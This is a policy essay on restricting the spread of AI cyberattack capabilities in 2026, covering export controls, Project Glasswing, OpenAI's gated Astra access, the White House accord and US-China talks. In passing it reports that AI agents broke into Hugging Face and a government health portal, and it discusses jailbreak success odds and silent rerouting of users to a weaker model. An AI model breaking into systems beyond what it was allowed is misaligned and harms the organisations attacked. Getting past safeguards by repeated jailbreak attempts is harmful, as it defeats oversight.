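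Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the cyberattack capabilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The proposed ban cannot fully explain these decisions because, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes, Alibaba had also kept its best model closed in April, apparently for business reasons. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and so may be able to restore abilities that the developer removed.

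If these limits last, they would do more to slow the spread of cyberattack skills than anything the United States did to Anthropic in June. But they would not affect models people have already downloaded. The security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### What happened to encryption

The United States has tried before to control something that anyone can copy. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. American companies could usually export only products with short keys, with a common limit of 40 bits, while American customers could buy 128-bit products. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. The National Security Agency could easily search all the possible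 40-bit keys, and by 1995 so could a French student with access to enough idle computers.

Woodward and Rogoyski give the usual reasons why the controls failed. The mathematics was in academic journals, programmers outside the United States wrote their own software, and American companies lost sales to them. Supporters of one encryption program, PGP, legally exported its source code as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. The government dropped most of the restrictions by 2000, but many programs kept supporting the weak export keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

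The encryption precedent is a bad sign for controls on published weights, but the cases differ in important ways. An encryption program ran on any home computer, whereas Kimi K3's weights alone, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 20 H200 chips. Holding them would take three eight-chip servers, or roughly $900,000 at the previous section's price of $300,000 for a similar machine. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce that to two servers. Few criminals own such equipment, and a company that rents it out can at least ask who the customer is.

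Hardware is a lower barrier than its purchase price suggests, because an attacker needs it only for hours and can rent it for tens of dollars a run. The American threshold for rented computing, about 750 chips, is far too high to catch a customer who wants 20. Scarce hardware therefore limits how many attacks a group can run at once more than it limits who can run one. The barrier also falls as small models improve. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. That finding was for general tests, and small models may take longer to match the frontier at long cyberattacks.

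The other difference makes delay more valuable for AI. Encryption mainly protected the people who used it, so its spread made ordinary users safer and hindered spies and the police. The spread of a model that can break into networks hurts people who never chose to use it, and each month of delay gives them more time to prepare.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, a period in which defenders have the best models and most attackers do not. How much it is worth depends on how quickly the defenders repair their systems. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems of a certain kind get repaired every h months. After a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable is

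2^(−L/h)

The repair times below are invented, but they show where extra delay helps.

| Kind of system | Months to repair half | Still vulnerable after 6 months | Still vulnerable after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary company networks | 6 | 50% | 35% |
| Old power and water plants | 36 | 89% | 84% |

Three more months mostly benefit systems that fall between self-updating software, which is nearly safe already, and old plants, which are hardly safer after the three months.

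Some evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 an AI system built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about, and Google had it fixed before they could use it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. But organisations may already be unable to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. Most successful break-ins still exploit neglected basics such as old software and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without a frontier model.

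Security fixes also show attackers where to look for flaws. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the corrected code, but users had not yet received the update. An organisation that installs a fix months late may therefore be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which requires no control on AI.

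The case for delay also assumes that defenders have the better models, which depends on who gets access. A hospital in Spain cannot use the extra months if its security company may not use the model. The exemption of 26 June was better designed in this respect than the original order, because it let named organisations use Mythos 5 while most others waited. The order had locked those organisations out for the previous two weeks. The whole shutdown lasted 18 days, between a twelfth and a seventh of the 4 to 7 months that AISI thought defenders had.

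## Whether firms will keep to restrictions

Companies largely determine how many months defenders get. In the Cold War, a company could obey export rules or evade them, as Toshiba Machine did, but governments held the nuclear weapons. Even A. Q. Khan's network sold only designs and parts. An AI developer, by contrast, owns the finished capability and chooses who can use it, often before any official has examined the model. Each customer it turns away may go to a competitor.

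### What restraint costs each kind of company

Nvidia has a lot to gain from Chinese sales and doesn't see what its customers do with the chips. As long as it can sell every advanced chip elsewhere, obeying export controls costs it little. But a Chinese developer that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips may never come back, so Nvidia has reason to want Chinese customers even when it has no chips to spare. It responded to the 2022 controls by designing chips for China that fell just outside their limits. Chip makers will probably restrict their sales only as far as the law requires.

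Closed developers can refuse one customer or one kind of request and keep selling everything else. Restraint may even earn them money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A developer with such a business wants to limit access to approved users, but also to approve more of them over time.

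Open-weight developers give their models away to win users, and they cannot vet the people who download them. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes an American think tank's count of at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. These developers publish weights and also sell hosted access at prices meant to undercut American companies. They could therefore offer their most dangerous models only through hosted access, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen flagship. But Alibaba has a large cloud business to fall back on, and a smaller developer that stopped publishing weights might lose most of its users.

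Cloud providers know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. A job that occupies thousands of chips for months is probably training a large model. But a criminal running a finished model on twenty chips looks like any other small customer, and the provider can't easily check without reading data it has promised to keep private. A customer can also split its work among several providers, none of which sees the total.

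Some cloud providers also sell other companies' models, which gives them a reason to test those models. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told the White House about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. Amazon was reporting a business partner, since its cloud carries Anthropic's models.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks, and that similar abilities would soon reach people less committed to using them safely. The company wanted defenders to have a head start.

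Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

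On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

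By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. Its roughly 200 participants were at most about 0.1% of that number, although a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

The general public had to wait nine weeks. In its 2 June post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release at this level. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone. The safeguards may have been nearly finished when the company wrote the post, or competition may have hurried the release. Outsiders can't tell, which is a weakness of any restriction that a company sets and lifts by itself.

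Anthropic now restricts one version of the model and sells the other more widely. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that has three levels of access and is open to applications from any security team. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April prices. Giving more users access at a lower price helps defence, but it also makes vetting harder.

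### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it declared that the model had reached the company's Critical level and said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Two days later it released Astra widely with those features restricted.

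Access was then to expand through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. A second programme, Daybreak Red, serves customers who test systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

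That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who keep asking. Refusals therefore protect much better when the company also monitors accounts and makes it difficult to open new ones.

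In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and offered it first to a few Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, says that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, produced repairs for 948 possible flaws. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per possible flaw. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is reasonable, because vetting delays honest people outside the inner group and has no effect on a criminal who has already downloaded another model.

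### What the government can require

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a review of new models before release. It tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Officials would thus see the model before a group like Glasswing's participants did.

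All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, although Fried writes that the order requires companies to provide early access. Industry seems to have helped keep the order voluntary. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

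The administration also kept the details of the review secret. In early August it showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. There is a case for hiding the test questions, since developers could train their models on them, but the case for keeping a company's duties secret seems much weaker.

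Under the licensing clause, the order creates no power to license models, but the Commerce Department keeps its powers under other laws. Ten days later the department used its export powers against Anthropic. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, argues that the result is an ad hoc licensing regime. To get the June controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releasing existing and future models, and to report malicious activity. OpenAI then staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model.

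Rinehart is probably right about how this works in practice. OpenAI and Google had apparently received no legal order, but they had seen what happened to Anthropic. Still, a threat is a poor substitute for a law, because its strength depends on how much officials care at the time, and a court might decide that the department never had the power.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September has even less legal force. Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four things:

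- controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, but it contains no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. On 3 December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

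The accord may well make the companies more careful, but it does little for containment. Its four promises cover how a company controls its own models, and none specifies who may use a model, who may buy a chip or when a developer should withhold weights. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

### When one release undoes the rest

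Without a law, each company has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that n developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability. Holding it back costs a developer c in lost sales. If all of them hold back, each gains b, because there are fewer attacks and less risk of a disaster that turns customers and legislators against the industry. If even one releases, that gain disappears. A developer that thinks each of the others will hold back with probability p, independently, has reason to do the same if

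b × pⁿ⁻¹ > c

If b is twice c, the developer needs to be 50% confident that a single rival will keep to the restrictions, 84% confident in each of four rivals, or 93% confident in each of nine. The rivals are making the same calculation, so doubt about one company can lead to doubt about all of them.

If c is larger than b, a developer will release its model even when it is certain that the others won't. Only a law, a penalty or a payment can then change that decision. If b is larger, every developer would prefer general restraint and mainly needs to be sure that the others will hold back. Outside audits could provide that assurance only if rivals learn the results, but under the accord the auditors report to each company's own board.

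The formula exaggerates the problem in one way, because a rival's release does not undo the repairs defenders have already made. Anthropic held Mythos back even though it expected many other companies to have models as capable within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. A developer that expects others to release soon has less reason to hold back for a year, but it can still have good reason to hold back for two months and give defenders access so they can make repairs.

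The incentive to keep to restrictions also weakens as n, the number of developers at the same level, rises. The first developer to reach a level has no rival there, so its restraint works until another catches up. Restraint is therefore easier for the most advanced model than for one that is six months old, although the older model can do just as much harm to a hospital with unpatched software.

### What rivals did in 2026

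The first big test went badly, because OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to anyone while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview, a model of similar cyber ability.

Later in the year the companies behaved more alike. By August OpenAI had separate access levels for its cyber tools, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes. In September it restricted Astra's most dangerous features much as Anthropic had restricted those of Mythos. Six companies then made identical promises in the accord. This is evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that competition would make every company abandon restraint as soon as one did.

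But most of the commitments that rivals matched required little sacrifice. Audits cost little compared with training a model, and a restricted cyber product brings in revenue. OpenAI sacrificed more when it also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked the company's need for stronger safeguards to Astra's abilities and to an incident in which OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

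Government pressure is another possible explanation for this restraint. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after the June order against Anthropic, and several Chinese companies held back weights or cyber abilities around the time Beijing proposed to control exports of both. We can't tell from one year how much of the restraint would last if officials lost interest. It also wasn't universal. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and one company publishing a model is enough to end containment of abilities at that level.

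### Who should decide

The Stimson Center's analysis argues that restricted releases concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. Its best example is a small one from Anthropic's release of Fable 5. The model's safeguards passed risky requests to an older, weaker model and told the user, except when they flagged a request as possible distillation. In those cases the user got the weaker model's answer and had no way of knowing it. AI researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

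Access also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, were among Glasswing's launch partners, so they could use Mythos Preview before most of their competitors. Anthropic had good reason to choose them, because many organisations depend on their products. But a company that decides which businesses are safe enough to have a tool also decides which get an advantage, and excluded competitors have no obvious way to appeal.

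Fried is more concerned about a company's power over the state. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk. One federal court blocked the label in March, while another declined to suspend the government's action in April. Fried thinks elected governments should decide what counts as a weapon or as adequate human control, rather than suppliers through their terms of service. The dispute also worries people who distrust the government, because officials who can punish a company for its contract terms could use safety reviews to do the same.

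The main argument for leaving the decision to developers is speed. Developers see what a model can do before anyone else, and they can change who has access within hours. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview eight weeks before the executive order, when it had no official rules to follow. In August, four months after the model was announced, the government was still discussing its review framework with companies.

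The government can also move fast, as it did against Fable 5, but in June officials lacked detailed knowledge of the model and a published standard for using it. Developers have the knowledge, but they also have a stake in the decision. Fried reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican in May that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money shape the technology. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work.

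Speed is a good reason to let a developer make the first decision about a new model, but a much weaker reason to let that decision stand for months without review. The developer could restrict a model on the day its tests show a danger, publish the criteria for access, and let applicants it refuses appeal to an outside body. This would help a small security company wrongly left off the list, but the outside body would need the power to overrule the developer, and neither the June order nor the accord provides for that.

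The Stimson Center would rather spend the effort on repairing software and making networks harder to attack than on restricting models. The two policies can work together, as when Glasswing restricted a model to get software repaired, but they can also compete for money and attention. The administration proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. That is seven times the value of the free use that Anthropic promised Glasswing's participants.

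## Whether governments see the same threat

Partners will restrict AI for longer if they see the danger as Washington does, but which partners Washington needs depends on its aim. To keep frontier AI from China, it needs the cooperation of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, mainly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It needs China's cooperation to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

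Washington wants China's help in guarding AI, but trying to keep the technology from China makes that help harder to get. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, the same day that President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's risks together. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on non-proliferation while they were rivals, but Washington was not then trying to keep the bomb from Moscow, which already had it.

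### Why the chip suppliers cooperate

A government's own fear of China should show in what it did before Washington asked for help. By that test, Japan is the most convinced of the threat. It appointed a minister for economic security in October 2021 and passed a law on the subject in May 2022, both before the first broad American chip controls. In July 2023, it restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.

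Japan's relations with China have since worsened for reasons that have little to do with AI. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China put 20 Japanese organisations under export controls and another 20 on a watchlist. China also demanded deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical (Yamaguchi, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Such measures probably deepen Japan's distrust, though they also remind its companies how costly a dispute with China can be.

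The Dutch record is more mixed. The Netherlands stopped ASML from shipping its best machines to China in 2019 after American officials lobbied for it, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) links the wider Dutch controls of 2023 to American pressure too. The Dutch also had their own worries about China. Their intelligence service has called it the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and in September 2025 the government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, because it feared the company would move its know-how to China. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

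South Korea has mostly followed American rules without adopting matching ones. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory-chip factories in China that need American equipment. The United States exempted them from its controls in 2022, then replaced the open-ended exemptions with yearly approvals in 2025. Both companies therefore have good reason to comply, whatever their government thinks of China. South Koreans also remember that in 2017 China closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, a Korean retailer, after South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system.

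Taiwan has the most to fear from China, which claims the island and threatens to take it by force. Even so, an American rule made TSMC stop taking orders from Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan's government didn't put Huawei on its own list of restricted buyers until 2025. Taiwan also worries that other countries will have less reason to protect it if it no longer makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and Washington wants TSMC to make more of them in Arizona.

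The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace much of this bargaining with a deadline. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones or face American restrictions. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that its Chinese customers already own. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He had lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, the same month his country joined an American chip pact. IO+ adds the complaint that Nvidia still sells to China, which resembles the European complaint about American grain in 1982.

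ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year. That would be about €9 billion a year at the pace of its record third quarter, when sales were €11.7 billion. An American threat has to outweigh the loss of those sales, and the bill is meant to make the threat more credible by writing the penalty into law. The bill might succeed, because ASML's best machines depend on a light source made in California. But Congress can't do much damage to ASML without also hurting American chipmakers, which need those machines.

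The bill could also provoke Beijing. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that it was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved their measures. The Nexperia affair suggests that next time some of the retaliation could fall on the Netherlands.

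### Countries that depend on American models

Most countries make neither frontier models nor the hardware behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski call these countries dependent states, and estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Kahl's figures for the two countries' companies add up to about 80%. After the June order, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning or any contractual remedy. Dependent states therefore know that being an ally does not secure their access.

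One response is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can use without another government's permission. Many sovereign AI plans are older than the June order. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for very large AI data centres, and later that year ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer. The order strengthened the case for such projects even if another cut-off is unlikely. If losing access would cost a country fifty times the yearly price of a fallback, a 2% chance of losing it each year is enough to justify the expense.

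Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control how and where they run models, and the data they use, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They write that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, an unchanged budget that covers the full cost today would cover between an eighth and about a fortieth of it in three years.

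Governments can get much of this control by running an open-weight model on domestic servers, and almost any government can afford the hardware. In late 2025, AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models. This was months before the June order, so fear of an American cut-off cannot fully explain interest in Chinese models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

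This fallback still depends on both powers. The servers usually need American-designed chips, and Beijing's draft rules could reduce the supply of new Chinese weights. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. But neither government can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, so at worst the country is left with a model that gradually falls behind.

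The November chip rule's licence requirement gave Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil another reason to look for alternatives. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Trump had signed a trade agreement with it earlier that week, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The rule exempts American companies, so these countries could still host American data centres. But on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that becomes policy, the exemption will do very little to help these countries.

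### The precedent of Galileo

European allies have faced a similar dependence in satellite navigation. The American military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS). It deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and it could deny the signal to a region in a crisis. In March 2002 European governments approved funds for their own system, Galileo. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, had objected that Galileo's signals might interfere with military ones. French President Jacques Chirac had warned that Europe would become a vassal without such projects. European governments also wanted the contracts and the technology, so concern about a cut-off was only part of their motive.

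The United States and the European Union agreed in 2004 that GPS and Galileo signals would not interfere with each other, and Galileo's first services began in December 2016. NATO survived the dispute easily. Allies can evidently fear the same enemy and still spend over €10 billion to depend less on the country that protects them.

European governments could also wait for Galileo, because finding a position on a map was much the same task in 2016 as in 2002, and a late system was still useful. A national AI model that took fourteen years to build would be of little use against attackers with newer models. Galileo is therefore good evidence that allies will pay for independence, but not that they can achieve it in frontier AI.

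### Two things to fear

Walt's four sources of threat help explain why a partner might worry about both powers at once. One of them, proximity, needs some adjustment for AI, because a hospital can use a foreign model every day even if the model's servers are an ocean away.

| Source of threat | Chinese AI | Dependence on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | An enormous industrial economy, but far less AI computing power than America has | Most of the world's AI computing power |
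| Proximity | Chinese forces close to Taiwan and Japan | American models and cloud services in daily use |
| Offensive capability | Hacking with AI, and control of vital minerals | The ability to cut off models and chips |
| Perceived intent | The claim to Taiwan, and punishment of trading partners | An order that treated allies much like rivals |

The balance differs by country. For Taiwan, the possibility of a Chinese invasion outweighs almost any fear of losing American software. Brazil is far from China and has no such reason to accept American restrictions. The Netherlands relies on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence against Russia, but IO+ reports that the Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act over sovereignty as well as economic harm.

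Walt was explaining military alliances, and losing access to an AI model is much less serious than losing territory, so fear of dependence is unlikely to push a NATO member into an alliance with China. It is more likely to lead governments to buy from both sides, and to seek exemptions from American rules or enforce them half-heartedly. CoCom's history suggests that such behavior can weaken controls considerably even if no partner formally leaves.

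### What Washington and Beijing mean by AI safety

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans concentrated on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has attended unofficial meetings of experts from both countries, describes a similar difference at those meetings. Chinese participants mostly discuss existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules and the registration of models with regulators, while American participants worry more about future models that might deceive people or escape control.

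American officials do not always share their own experts' priorities. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026), a fear Beijing cannot share. The two governments' concerns overlap more on criminals and terrorists. An American Treasury official named threats from such groups as a subject for talks in April, and China's commerce ministry gave them as a reason for its proposed export limits in October.

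In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Trump gave them some evidence in September, when he claimed a lead of at least a year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, because the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union when they negotiated it.

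China's proposals give a larger role to developing countries. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. These ideas suit China, whose companies want foreign users for their open models. The 2023 initiative also called for keeping AI from terrorists and organised criminals, but set up no way to do so. A deal with Washington alone could weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

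### From the September channel to Shenzhen

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

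In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests incidents such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal.

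On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, the Shenzhen meeting produced mostly general promises. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control.

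Bessent then announced a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a precise promise of this kind would limit only how the two governments use AI, and would not keep a dangerous model from anyone else.

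Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would cover. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems accurate, since Bessent presents the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

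China promised more cooperation on AI three days after the new chip controls, so American pressure has evidently not stopped the talks, though it may limit what they can achieve. The scandal over diverted Nvidia chips has probably also reduced the chance of AI safety talks, Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA, because it exposed a fight inside the administration and Chinese officials no longer know whom to deal with.

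### What could bring governments closer

A serious incident might frighten governments into agreement. Geopolitechs gives the example of Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of April 1986, which led to international rules on reporting accidents. Governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months, but it did not limit which reactors they could build. The AI incidents of 2026 have likewise led to an agreement on a reporting channel, but agreed limits on models have so far only been promised.

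A shock can also divide partners. The same article cites Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which damaged trust between the United States and Europe and encouraged European governments to seek control over their own data. An AI disaster would probably bring Washington and Beijing together only if neither could easily blame the other. An accident that hurt both might have that effect, but if criminals used a Chinese open model to shut down American hospitals, many Americans would demand tighter controls on China.

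The United States and China could begin joint testing before a disaster. American experts have suggested that the two countries could compare safety tests and risk assessments without sharing their models. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would let foreign intelligence services study Chinese companies and their data. Many of them would not accept inspections of model weights and training data, but promises that nobody can check would provide little assurance.

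Testing a model through hosted access might be a workable compromise. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is modest evidence that outsiders can learn something useful about a Chinese model without inspecting its weights. It doesn't show that Chinese and American officials would agree on how dangerous the model was, given the results, or that the company would later release the same version the assessors tested.

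Guaranteed access would do more for the allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate it before the next crisis. A guarantee could include notice before any cut-off and continued service for hospitals, power companies and the firms that defend their networks. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group is a good precedent, because it gave allies a say in nuclear planning while the United States was asking them to give up their own bombs. Guaranteed access to AI could similarly make export controls look more like shared protection and less like a way to keep allies dependent.

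Such guarantees would limit Washington's freedom to act quickly, and they could let capabilities leak through an ally with poor security. They would also have to bind officials who might later want to break them. Lutnick imposed and lifted the June restrictions by letter, so an ally that received its guarantee in another letter would have good reason to keep paying for a fallback.
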